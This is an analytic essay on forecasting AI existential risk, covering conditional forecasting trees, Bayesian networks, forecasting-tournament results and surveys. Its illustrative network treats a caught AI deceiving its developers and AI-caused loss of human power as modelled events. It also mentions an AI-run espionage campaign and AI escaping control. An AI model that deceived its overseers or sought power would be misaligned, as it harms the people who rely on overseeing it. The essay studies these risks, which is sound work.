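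### Sixteen futures

Ratings of individual questions are not enough to build a tree, because the questions overlap. The superforecasters' average relative risks for four leading questions were 23.2 (a million deaths), 13.4 (people shut out of banking and voting), 2.4 (a power-seeking AI) and 1.9 (pathogens). Multiplying all four would raise the forecast about 1,400-fold, from 0.25% to more than 300%.

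Seven superforecasters therefore estimated the probability of each of the 16 combinations of yes and no answers to those four questions, and the probability of extinction given that combination. The 16 combination probabilities had to add up to 100%, and a spreadsheet showed each person the overall chance of extinction that their answers implied.

The group put that overall chance at 0.94%. It would be 10.7 times as high, or about 10%, if all four events happened, and 0.3 times as high, or about 0.3%, if none did. In a simpler version of the tree with only pathogens and a million deaths, the superforecasters gave a 2.8% chance that both would happen, and would put extinction at 6.2% if both did. Even if all four events happened, they would on average consider extinction less likely than the experts already did.

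The 0.94% is itself odd, since the same people had averaged about 0.25% in July 2023. Two of the seven had raised their estimates by the second survey, in early 2024, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The remaining five gave the same estimates as before. The two changes add half a percentage point to the group's average. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the changes may have been due to events between the surveys or to the exercise of thinking through the scenarios.

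Most of the remaining 0.2 points probably comes from the researchers averaging the probabilities of each scenario separately from the forecasts of extinction within it. Suppose one person gives a scenario a 10% chance and extinction a 1% chance within it, while another gives 1% and 50%. The scenario adds 0.1 points to the first person's overall risk and 0.5 to the second's, an average of 0.3. But averaging separately gives a 5.5% chance of the scenario and a 25.5% chance of extinction within it, which multiply to 1.4%. People who think an event is unlikely but would change their forecast greatly if it happened, as in the worked example, can therefore inflate the risk calculated from a group's tree.

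### Updates that people predict for themselves

Every VOI in the study depends on how forecasters think they would update on an answer, and the formula doesn't measure whether that update would be correct. Someone who wrongly believed that booming AI revenue makes extinction very likely would give the revenue question a high VOI, and their forecasts would get worse when the answer came in.

There is little evidence on how well people make such conditional forecasts. Many of the superforecasters and experts initially gave answers implying that extinction and the indicator event together were more likely than extinction alone, and had to revise them. The time horizon is another problem, because most research on forecasting accuracy covers questions that resolve within two years.

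The superforecasters' judgements were unstable between their quick forecasts and their careful ones, made about two months later. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between the VOIs from the two rounds was 0.03. All of the superforecasters with data from both rounds had given the revenue question a VOI of zero in the quick round, yet it came second in the careful one. The person who gave the 25% score had given the same question 1.8% two months earlier, although its wording hadn't changed. Some of this instability must be due to haste, since the first round allowed only a minute per question, and the wording of a few questions did change.

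The correlation for the later questions was 0.99, but a single extreme value can produce such a correlation almost by itself, and one superforecaster's very high score for the question about a million deaths appeared in both rounds. The correlations for the other late questions were between 0.1 and 0.4.

The changes between the July 2023 and early 2024 surveys are also large compared with the effects the study was meant to measure. One superforecaster's estimated probability of extinction more than quadrupled while all four questions in the tree were still open. The group's average relative risk was below four for most indicator questions. A person's forecast could therefore change more before any question resolves than they expect most of the answers to change it.

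McCaslin and colleagues propose asking the forecasters again once the 2030 questions have resolved and comparing their new estimates with the ones they predicted they would give. This would show how well people predict their own updates, but not whether the new estimates are more accurate. Testing accuracy requires an ultimate question whose answer is known.

### Language models that write the questions

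The process was expensive, and the researchers suggested that language models might do some of it more cheaply. Others have since automated question writing. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes AI agents that wrote 1,499 forecasting questions, about 96% of them clear and checkable. In *Paper-to-Forecast*, Hillebrandt (2026) used language models to draft more than 300 questions from research papers and cut them to 16. A full run typically cost $15 to $30. His system ranks questions by qualities such as importance, neglectedness and urgency. Neither project measures how much the answer to one question would change the forecast for another.

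Dai and colleagues, some of whom work at the Forecasting Research Institute, measured how much market prices moved when an indicator question resolved, instead of asking people to predict how their own forecasts would change. They took 293 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, such as whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 would be returned by the end of the year. For each question, eight language models read the same news articles from before a chosen date and wrote one indicator question that would resolve within about 30 days of that date. Another model worked out whether and when the indicator had resolved. The researchers then calculated the KL divergence between the average market price in the 24 hours before the indicator resolved and the average in the 24 hours after.

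The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits per question. Moments picked at random averaged 0.007 bits, and the largest price movements, picked with hindsight, averaged 0.129 bits. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing. More capable models generally wrote more informative questions (correlation 0.90). The design requires events that happened after the models' training, so it could not include the newest models.

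The Louvre case shows how much a question's exact wording matters. Claude Opus 4.6 generated a question about whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect. When they arrested two, the chance of the jewels' return rose from about 24% to 43%, and the question scored 0.135 bits. DeepSeek-V3.1 generated a question about whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The charges came four days later, after traders already knew about the arrests, and that question scored 0.002 bits. Among pairs of questions with nearly the same meaning, 24% resolved differently.

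Dai and colleagues also tested whether the answers helped anyone forecast. They gave three other language models the answers to Claude Opus 4.6's questions, and the models' average Brier score on the original questions improved from 0.198 to 0.176. This is evidence of updates that proved right, which the 2024 study could not provide. It is modest evidence, though. Across all eight models, the indicator questions resolved as yes in 32% of cases where the final answer was yes and in 30% where it was no, a difference that could easily be chance. (Some of the indicators may have pointed towards a no, which would hide part of the connection.)

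Market prices have problems too. Other news can arrive on the same day, and 64% of the indicator questions resolved as no simply because nothing had happened by the deadline, which seldom moves a price much. A more serious problem is that we see only one answer to each question, so Dai and colleagues can estimate the average VOI of a model's questions but not the VOI of any single question.

Even an average would be hard to obtain this way for extinction, because it would require a market whose price responds sensibly to news about a risk in 2100. Traders have little reason to bet on extinction, since no one would be alive to collect the winnings.

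## What does a Bayesian network add?

The superforecasters who filled in the sixteen-scenario tree had to judge every combination of answers themselves. With a Bayesian network, a forecaster writes down a small number of local probabilities and a computer works out the rest. The network can also include events that are not steps towards catastrophe. For example, an AI system's deception of its developers may do no harm, but discovering it can still change the forecast, because whatever caused the deception may also cause something worse later.

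### Nodes, arrows and tables

Each event in a Bayesian network is a node. An arrow from one node to another means that the probability of the second event depends on the first. The first node is called a "parent" of the second. Every node has a conditional probability table, which gives the event's probability for each combination of its parents' outcomes. A node without parents has a single probability. The arrows may not form a loop.

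The probability of any complete set of answers is the product of one entry from each table:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁|parents of x₁) × P(x₂|parents of x₂) × … × P(xₙ|parents of xₙ)

This is the chain rule, except that each event's probability is conditional only on its parents. The assumption is that once the parents are known, the other earlier events make no further difference.

For example, suppose a forecaster gives a 40% probability to alignment being hard, and these probabilities to three other events (the numbers are only for illustration):

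| Event | If alignment is hard | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Someone catches an AI system deceiving its developers | 80% | 40% |
| AI causes a high-impact failure | 65% | 10% |
| Humanity loses power, if there is such a failure | 40% | 5% |

Arrows run from hard alignment to each of the other three events, and from the failure to the loss of power. For simplicity, humanity never loses power without a failure first. If alignment is hard, the chance of losing power is 65% of 40%, or 26%. If it isn't, the chance is 10% of 5%, or 0.5%. The overall risk is therefore

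40% × 26% + 60% × 0.5% = 10.7%

Now someone catches an AI deceiving its developers. The incident is twice as likely if alignment is hard, so the odds of hard alignment go from 40:60 to 80:60, and its probability from 40% to 57.1%. The risk rises with it:

57.1% × 26% + 42.9% × 0.5% = 15.1%

If the deadline passes with no incident, the probability that alignment is hard falls to 18.2% and the risk falls to 5.1%. The update runs backwards along the arrow from the incident to its cause, then forwards along the arrows from the cause to the failure and the loss of power. A chain of premises has no rule for this update because the incident isn't a premise, so its probability isn't a factor that can be divided out.

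No arrow leads from the incident to the failure, so preventing the incident would not prevent the failure. If companies agreed to stop looking for deception, nobody would catch any, however hard alignment was, so the risk should stay at 10.7%. A forecaster who lowered it to 5.1% would be confusing not looking with looking and finding nothing. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who formalised Bayesian networks, also developed the mathematics for telling the two apart.

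Evidence can also overlap. If the high-impact failure happens before any news of deception, the probability of hard alignment rises to 81% and the risk to 33.4%. News of a deceptive incident would then raise the risk only to 36.4%. That is an increase of less than a tenth, compared with two-fifths when the news came first, because the failure already provided most of the same evidence. Multiplying the two relative risks would count some of the evidence twice.

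### Explaining away

Some incidents have other causes. Testers may, for example, put an AI system in a situation that tempts it to lie. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they do, whether or not alignment is hard, and that the chance of an incident is now as follows:

| | Alignment is hard | Alignment isn't hard |
|---|---|---|
| Testers tempt the system | 90% | 70% |
| They don't | 70% | 10% |

On average, an incident has an 80% chance if alignment is hard and a 40% chance if it isn't, so news of one still raises the risk from 10.7% to 15.1%. An investigation then reveals whether the testers tempted the system. If they did, the probability of hard alignment drops from 57% to 46%, and the risk drops to 12.3%. If they didn't, the probability rises to 82% and the risk to 21.5%.

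Statisticians call the first of these changes "explaining away". The two causes were independent before the incident, so learning about the testers' methods would not have changed the forecaster's view of alignment. After an incident, evidence for one cause weakens the case for the other. It doesn't remove the case entirely, since 12.3% is still higher than 10.7%. It would therefore be a mistake to dismiss an incident because the testers provoked it, or to ignore the provocation.

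### The price of a smaller table

The first network needs seven numbers: one for hard alignment and two for each of the other events. A full tree for the same four events needs 15, since there are 16 combinations and their probabilities must add to 100%. Adding the testers brings the network to ten numbers and the tree to 31. The superforecasters' tree also needs 31, with 15 for the combinations of four answers and one for extinction under each of the 16 combinations. With ten yes-or-no events, a full tree needs 1,023 numbers, while a network in which no event has more than two parents needs at most 40.

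The forecaster avoids estimating these numbers by leaving out arrows, but each missing arrow is an assumption that may be wrong. The example has no arrow from the incident to the failure, which assumes that nobody reacts to the incident. Suppose an incident prompts governments to adopt rules that halve the chance of a failure, whether or not alignment is hard. The risk after an incident is then 7.5% instead of 15.1%. The risk beforehand also falls, to 6.5%, because it allows for the possible reaction. An incident still raises the risk slightly, but it would lower the risk if the rules cut the chance of a failure by more than about two-thirds.

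Forecasters can also go wrong by treating two related incidents as separate evidence. If the incidents are independent once we know how hard alignment is, the second doubles the odds again and raises the risk to 19.0%. If the second is the same model misbehaving in the same way at another company, it adds almost nothing, and the risk should stay near 15.1%. Adding a node for the flaw the incidents share fixes this, but each such node needs more numbers, and nobody has good data for them.

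### MTAIR

In 2019, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah mapped the main disagreements about AI risk. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project set out to extend their map and turn it into software that could calculate probabilities. In July 2021, the project began publishing its work in a series of posts, introduced by *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (Davidmanheim, 2021). The posts covered routes to human-level AI, how suddenly progress might come, whether AI systems would develop their own aims in training, what safety research could do about it, and how things could go wrong. The arrows in the map show which beliefs should inform which others, and they need not represent causes.

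The project got much further in mapping the arguments than in quantifying them. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes an initial version of the software that can take in probability estimates. Some of the team then tried the approach on Carlsmith's smaller argument. In *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, they put his six premises into an interactive model of about 150 parts, along with estimates from the people who reviewed his report for Open Philanthropy. The median of the reviewers' implied probabilities was 9.15%. Users can set their own estimates with sliders, choose which reviewers to trust, and decide how much weight to give broader considerations, such as the idea that a more capable "second species" would displace us.

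The model is useful for finding which opinion most affects the result, but it still works much like a chain. It has no hidden causes that we could learn about from an incident, and the forecast changes only when somebody moves a slider. It also treats uncertainty about one premise as independent of uncertainty about the others, although the team concedes this is probably wrong. Judging by the survey of 42 forum readers, the assumption may matter a good deal.

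### Networks that use benchmark scores

The most developed networks about AI deal with cyberattacks, where there is at least some data. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine for the non-profit SaferAI in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The networks cover attacks ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each estimates the yearly damage from one kind of attack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attacks each attacker makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The chance of success depends on a chain of steps, such as getting into a computer network and moving from one machine to another.

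The root of each network is an AI system's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. The score plays the same role as hard alignment in the example above. An AI that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others, and making every step depend on the score captures some of that connection.

To fill in the tables, the researchers asked experts, for example, how likely an attacker is to complete a given step with help from an AI that can solve problems up to a given difficulty. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part. These experts covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies. It required 50 estimates from each expert, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability. According to SaferAI's own account, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, this took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

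For the other scenarios, the researchers had a language model answer in the roles of five imaginary experts. On the ransomware scenario, which human experts had also estimated, the model's probabilities were on average within 6% of the humans'. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the factors are multiplied, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times the model's.

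Murray and colleagues then entered real scores. In October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve 55% of the problems in the Cybench benchmark, and a version of OpenAI's Codex solved 12.5% of those in BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. With these scores, expected damage was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. This updates the estimates using real evidence, but only about what AI can do, and that evidence predates the much stronger models companies have released since. SaferAI says it has not yet checked the networks against data on actual attacks.

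These networks also don't allow the full two-way reasoning of the example. Each step of an attack depends only on the benchmark score and the step before it, which is enough to estimate whether the whole attack will succeed. Murray and colleagues warn that it isn't enough for other questions, such as how likely one step is to succeed given that some other step did. So if successful break-ins rose, one could not properly use that to update the rest of the network.

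In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (January 2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley propose using Bayesian networks to decide when a risk has become intolerable. AI companies already publish thresholds for dangerous cyber abilities, but the researchers object that most rely on vague words such as "meaningful" and on a strict yes-or-no test. They suggest a final node with states such as low, medium, high and intolerable, whose probabilities would change as test results and reports of attacks came in. Regulators could also set that node to "intolerable" and see which causes became more likely, so they would know what to watch.

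The proposal has not yet been used to follow a risk over time, but it includes a good test, which is to give the network only the data available before a known incident and check whether it would have predicted the incident. An obvious candidate is the espionage campaign that Anthropic described in November 2025, in which AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work for a Chinese state-sponsored group. If the network would have assigned such a campaign a probability near zero, it would need to be fixed before anyone relied on it for a threshold.

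### What the builders have not solved

Some of the same researchers brought 22 experts together to discuss such models. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, list the questions that came up, and independence is among the most serious. Most current models assume that their parameters are independent, and the assumption is rarely justified. Allowing for dependence quickly gets harder as a model gains parameters, because five parameters have ten pairs that might be correlated and ten have 45. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, likewise find that published attempts to put numbers on AI risk tend to overlook dependence.

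Most of the models are also static. Attackers and defenders respond to each other, but a network without loops can't represent this feedback directly. One way to represent it is to use a separate node for each period, so that an incident in 2028 affects the rules in 2029, which affect the chance of a failure in 2030. This again multiplies the number of probabilities to estimate.

The participants also did not agree on how often to update the models. They generally thought that a fixed schedule would not be enough, and that important news should trigger an update, such as the release of a much more capable AI, a new kind of attack or the failure of a central assumption. Loss of control, the subject of Carlsmith's argument, is harder to model than cyberattacks. Modellers of cyberattacks can take their steps from a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, but no comparable catalogue exists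 of the ways an AI might escape control, and there are no past catastrophes of this kind to test a model against.

### Does drawing the structure improve forecasts?

Some evidence comes from prediction markets outside AI. In an ordinary prediction market, each question has its own price, which does not respond to news about another question until someone trades on it. Laskey and Twardy (2012), in *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, describe a market that also lets people bet on how events are connected, such as whether the Democrats will win Pennsylvania if they win Ohio. A Bayesian network keeps all the prices consistent. If the questions in the example above were on such a market, a large bet on a deceptive incident would automatically raise the price of a loss of human power.

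George Mason University ran two public markets of this kind with money from the American intelligence agencies' research programme. The first, DAGGRE, was mainly about world events, and the second, SciCast, was about science and technology. They showed that large numbers of connected questions can run on one network. It is harder to say how much the connections helped, because a market may forecast well due to good traders or good incentives, and comparing it with a simple average of opinions doesn't separate these from the effect of the connections. Laskey and Twardy also remark that the simple average has been surprisingly difficult to beat.

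Experiments on BARD, a system from a team led by Monash University, come closer to isolating the effect. BARD teaches beginners to build a Bayesian network and lets a group improve it through rounds of anonymous discussion. *Individuals vs. BARD* (2020) reports an experiment in which 256 people worked on three reasoning problems over five weeks. Twenty-five teams of six to nine used BARD, and 58 individuals used ordinary office software. The BARD teams did better on all three problems, by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations of the individuals' scores.

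That is a very large effect, but the winners had teammates as well as networks. An earlier experiment is better evidence for the networks themselves, because people worked alone. Those with BARD beat those with general training in probability by about 0.8 standard deviations. In both experiments, though, the researchers wrote the problems, and the correct answers followed from the information given. People are bad at combining probabilities in their heads, and a network does it for them. The experiments didn't test whether people can find the right causes and probabilities for something that has never happened, which is most of the difficulty with AI catastrophe.

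A reader of SaferAI's account doubted that the structure helps at all with cyberattacks. He suspected that experts would do better if they read a description of the AI system and estimated the yearly damage directly. Multiplying the number of attackers by the attacks each one makes and the damage per attack leaves out, for instance, that a highly profitable attack will attract many more attackers and that heavy losses will make defenders spend more. An expert who estimates the total can allow for such effects without specifying how they work.

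SaferAI's researchers replied that experts had found narrow questions easier, and that experts answering broad ones often imagine very different scenarios without realising it. But they agreed that this gain might be lost when the narrow answers are combined, and said it would be interesting to compare the two methods. The reader's objection seems strong to me as far as accuracy is concerned. The case for the network is better when the aim is to learn which step matters most or why two experts disagree.

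The history of nuclear power supports this more modest case. In 1975, American regulators published the first large study to calculate the risk of a reactor accident step by step. Critics attacked its probabilities, and in 1979 the regulators withdrew support for some of its findings. But the study had also found that much of the danger came from series of small faults rather than the single dramatic failures that most worried regulators. The accident at Three Mile Island, also in 1979, began with a series of small faults.

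### When people would draw different graphs

All of this assumes that people can agree on the nodes and arrows. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the last of MTAIR's posts, points out that when the structure isn't disputed, a modeler can draw it, ask experts to correct it, and then collect the numbers. Experts on AI risk disagree about the structure as well as the numbers.

Hickman and Agrawal, who worked on conditional forecasting from 2023 to 2024, attribute this to people thinking in different "primitives", or basic concepts. In *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, they imagine two forecasters, Arjun and Bernice. Arjun thinks institutions have a general level of competence, so once he knows how a government handled one crisis, he learns little from how it handled another. Bernice thinks competence varies from crisis to crisis,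 so she would want to know about both. A graph that fits one forecaster's view will misrepresent the other's, and the numbers they enter won't show why they disagree.

Two people can give each event the same probability and still update differently. Suppose Arjun accepts the first network in this section. Bernice also gives a 56% overall chance to a deceptive incident and 10.7% to a loss of human power, but she thinks that incidents depend only on how hard people look for them. After an incident, Arjun's probability of a loss of human power rises to 15.1%, while Bernice's stays at 10.7%. Asking them in advance what they would believe after an incident would have revealed this disagreement, which didn't show in their forecasts for the individual events.

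Someone who trusts the two graphs equally should move to 12.9%, halfway between their estimates. Both graphs gave the incident the same probability, so it is no reason to prefer either one. Later events can shift the weights, but slowly. After the incident, Arjun puts the chance of a high-impact failure at 41% and Bernice puts it at 32%. If one follows, the weight on Arjun's graph rises only from 50% to 56%.

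Hickman and Agrawal would therefore have people draw their own trees, forecast on each other's, and discuss where their answers differ. They tested part of this idea at a forecasting conference in 2023. Half the participants wrote intermediate questions for a hard problem, such as what share of married couples worldwide will be same-sex in 2050, and the other half judged the questions by forecasting with them. A version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task also wrote some questions. The judges didn't know which questions were the model's, but on average they found those more informative. The trial was very small, and it measured how much people expected to learn from the questions, not whether their forecasts became more accurate.

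## Do accurate short-term forecasters hold a particular view of AI catastrophe?

When two forecasters disagree about the graph and the numbers, we can compare their track records. If the people who did best on recent questions also tended to agree about AI catastrophe, their view would deserve extra weight, although nobody can check it yet. The largest test of this idea uses the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022.

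### Four months of argument

The tournament's 169 participants answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, some of them about dates as late as 2100. (*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives the number of questions as 59, probably because it counts a question about several dates only once.) Eighty participants were superforecasters and 89 were experts, who typically worked on these threats at universities, laboratories or think tanks. Participants first forecast alone, then joined a group made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later, the superforecasters and experts argued with each other. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

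The organisers could pay for accuracy only on the nearer-term questions. For questions about years after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring. They also gave prizes for well-argued explanations.

The two groups finished far apart on AI. The median AI expert put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Both groups had good reason to share their best arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither materially changed the other's views. The gap was wider in a later Forecasting Research Institute project with 22 people who disagreed about the risk, at 20% against 0.12% for existential catastrophe.

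The reciprocal scores were an early hint that better forecasters were less worried. In both groups, people who were good at predicting other participants' answers tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. But superforecasters scored higher than experts on this measure only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and they were no better at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social circle who have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so they may have known what their friends would say. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, which would give anyone with an unusually high forecast a poor reciprocal score whether or not the forecast was right. A better test would have to compare forecasts with actual outcomes, which were not yet available.

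### Thirty-eight answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute released its analysis that September and summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' lead (ratio) |
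|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

If each group were one forecaster and the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios, as with Carlsmith and the superforecasters. The product would favor the experts by 65 to 1, so anyone who had trusted the two groups equally on AI would become almost sure that the experts were the better guide.

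The four results are far from independent, though, because all of them depend on how fast language models improved. Suppose AI progress can be either fast or slow, and each result has an 80% chance if it is fast and a 2% chance if it is slow. A superforecaster who gives fast progress a 10% chance will give each result about 10%, and an expert who gives it 30% will give each about 25%, close to the real averages. Treating the results as independent and multiplying the four ratios of the expert's probability to the superforecaster's would put the expert ahead by about 45 to 1. But the superforecaster gives all four results together a 4.1% chance and the expert gives them 12.3%, so the correct lead is 3 to 1. The other three results add little after the first, because both forecasters already think progress was probably fast.

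The Olympiad result was also counted partly because it came early. The question asked in which year AI would win gold, so it would still be open if the systems had failed in July 2025. This is Lehmann's bias again, although it makes little difference to the comparison here. The gold put the experts ahead by 1.32 on the log score, whereas without a gold by then, the superforecasters would have been ahead by only 0.07.

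The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on green technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, the experts' was $3.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and green technology, which made their forecasts more accurate only for AI.

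Superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. The most accurate group of participants scored only 0.18 standard deviations better than the least accurate, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and these experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. But individual participants did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend.

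The Institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their forecasts of long-run risks, including human extinction from AI by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant. When the researchers sorted participants into four groups from least to most accurate, greater accuracy was not associated with any particular view of the risks.

### How much a missing correlation can tell

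Superforecasters didn't clearly outscore experts on the resolved questions, which weakens a popular argument for preferring their median of 0.38% to the experts' 3%. Within each group, the people who doubted catastrophe had no clear lead over the more worried, and worried experts didn't have a better overall record either. Someone who gave the two medians equal weight before the study, and so believed about 1.7%, has no reason to change that estimate based on the overall scores.

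It is harder to say that accuracy and views about AI catastrophe are unrelated. With 169 people, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a real one of up to about 0.15 in either direction. That would be small enough to ignore if the accuracy scores measured skill well. But a person's score on 38 questions is partly luck, and luck hides any connection between skill and opinion:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the differences in scores that reflects lasting skill)

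If lasting skill accounted for only a quarter of the variance in people's scores, the observed correlation would be the true one multiplied by the square root of a quarter, so a true correlation of 0.3 would look like 0.15. A true correlation of 0.3 would be large enough to matter when deciding whom to trust, and the study could easily have missed it.

The 38 questions also provide less information than 38 unrelated ones would. Someone who was lucky about one language benchmark was probably lucky about the next. If the average correlation in luck between pairs of questions were just 0.1, the whole set would provide about as much information as eight independent questions.

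Many of the questions barely separate good forecasters from bad ones, because they were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Suppose one person gives an event 1%, another gives it 5%, and it doesn't happen. The first person beats the second by 0.04 on the log score. It would take 32 such questions to make as much difference between the two groups as the Olympiad result did.

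These questions reveal little, but they tend to favour people who give low probabilities to dramatic events. A rule that predicts no change scores better than most thoughtful people on such a list, although it would have been badly wrong about every AI benchmark in the table. If the people who doubted that anyone would use a nuclear weapon by 2025 also doubted AI catastrophe, the choice of questions gave the sceptics a small advantage. The worried participants may have made up for it on other questions.

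Most of the resolved questions were about bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy or carbon capture, not AI. The correlation in the Institute's summary uses a single accuracy score for each person, so a forecaster who knew a lot about AI but little about hydrogen would look average. Comparing AI extinction forecasts with accuracy on the AI questions alone would be more relevant. The group averages suggest that this correlation might be positive, since AI experts were both more worried than superforecasters and more accurate about AI. But that is only two data points, and specialists would be expected to know more about benchmarks whatever they thought about extinction. The correlation would be convincing only if it also held within each group.

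Even if accurate short-term forecasters did hold a particular view of AI catastrophe, the evidence would rest on a few questions whose outcomes share one cause. Language models improved faster than nearly everyone expected between 2022 and 2025, so anyone who habitually predicts fast progress did well. The same habit would have led to poor forecasts in a slow period.

### From benchmarks to extinction

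Even a perfect record of predicting AI benchmark scores would be little evidence that a forecaster is right about most of the argument for catastrophe. The scores are evidence about Carlsmith's first premise, that people will be able to build the systems. His main disagreement with the superforecasters who reviewed his report was about what would happen after deployment, which benchmarks such as mathematics exams don't measure.

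A survey after the tournament lets us estimate how much of the disagreement was about capability. It asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, and defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the economy just as profoundly. The first row of the table gives the same people's answers about extinction caused by AI without that assumption.

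| Forecast | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

If the surprises of 2025 had convinced every superforecaster that AGI was certain to arrive by 2070, their median for 2100 would, on these answers, have risen to about 1%. That is more than four times their earlier median, but half of what the experts believed without assuming anything about AGI. The ratio between the groups would have shrunk from about nine to six, so benchmark results could account for only part of the disagreement.

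In the last row, which assumes AGI and allows another century, the superforecasters come within a factor of 2.3 of the experts. Some of their apparent disagreement about whether AI will cause extinction may therefore be about how long it would take. These figures are rough because only about 23 experts answered, compared with 78 superforecasters, and the survey question did not define extinction or specify that AI had to be the cause.

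Participants' written arguments show why capability news has such a limited effect. Some doubted that AGI would come soon, citing a long history of failed predictions. But perhaps the most common argument against extinction was that it is extremely hard to kill nearly everyone. One team noted that uncontacted peoples number about ten thousand, twice the tournament's threshold of 5,000 survivors. Others thought an AI would have no reason to spend resources hunting people who posed no threat to it, or that the world's armed forces would fight back. A forecaster could fully accept these arguments against extinction and still predict every benchmark exactly.

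Conversely, someone could have expected slow progress and been badly wrong about the Olympiad, but still believe that any AGI, whenever it came, would almost certainly seize power. Their poor forecasts of benchmark results would be a reason to doubt their dates for AGI, but only a weak reason to doubt their view of what AGI would do.

### A survey of mostly worried people

The tournament took place before the release of ChatGPT, and its forecasters were predicting these results up to three years ahead. In a newer survey, the AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI progress during 2025, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reviewed their accuracy. Most respondents came through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to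 "extremely bad" outcomes like human extinction.

These mostly worried people forecast benchmark scores well:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey began | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
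| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The near-perfect forecast on FrontierMath was partly a coincidence. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. People who answered before the announcement mostly guessed too low and those who answered after mostly guessed too high, so the overall median was almost exactly right.

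They did less well on questions about the effects of AI. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. Some respondents gave ranges they were 80% sure contained the answer. Only 58% of the ranges for revenue contained it, compared with 87% for SWE-Bench Verified.

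The questions closest to catastrophe were whether OpenAI would raise its own danger ratings for its models in four areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings and dropped the fourth area, persuasion, from its framework, so that question had no answer. The three medians get a log score of −2.15, slightly worse than the −2.08 for forecasting 50% each time. Though worried about AI, the forecasters underestimated biological risk in particular, because they didn't expect AI to give much useful help to people with only basic training.

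The ratings describe what a model can do, however, and give little evidence about whether it would seek power or whether people could stop it. The survey also had no separate group of sceptics to compare with the worried majority, so its results show that people who fear AI catastrophe can forecast AI benchmarks well a year ahead, but not that they do it better than people who don't. The survey did compare respondents by their timelines. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored an average of −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and those who expected them later averaged +0.059, a tiny difference on a leaderboard that runs from about −6 to 2 (p = 0.39).

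Timelines are only a rough guide to how worried someone is. But a quarter of 421 is about a hundred people, enough to compare those who put the probability of extremely bad outcomes at 10% or less with everyone else. That comparison would be an easy way to test the tournament's finding on questions that were all about AI.

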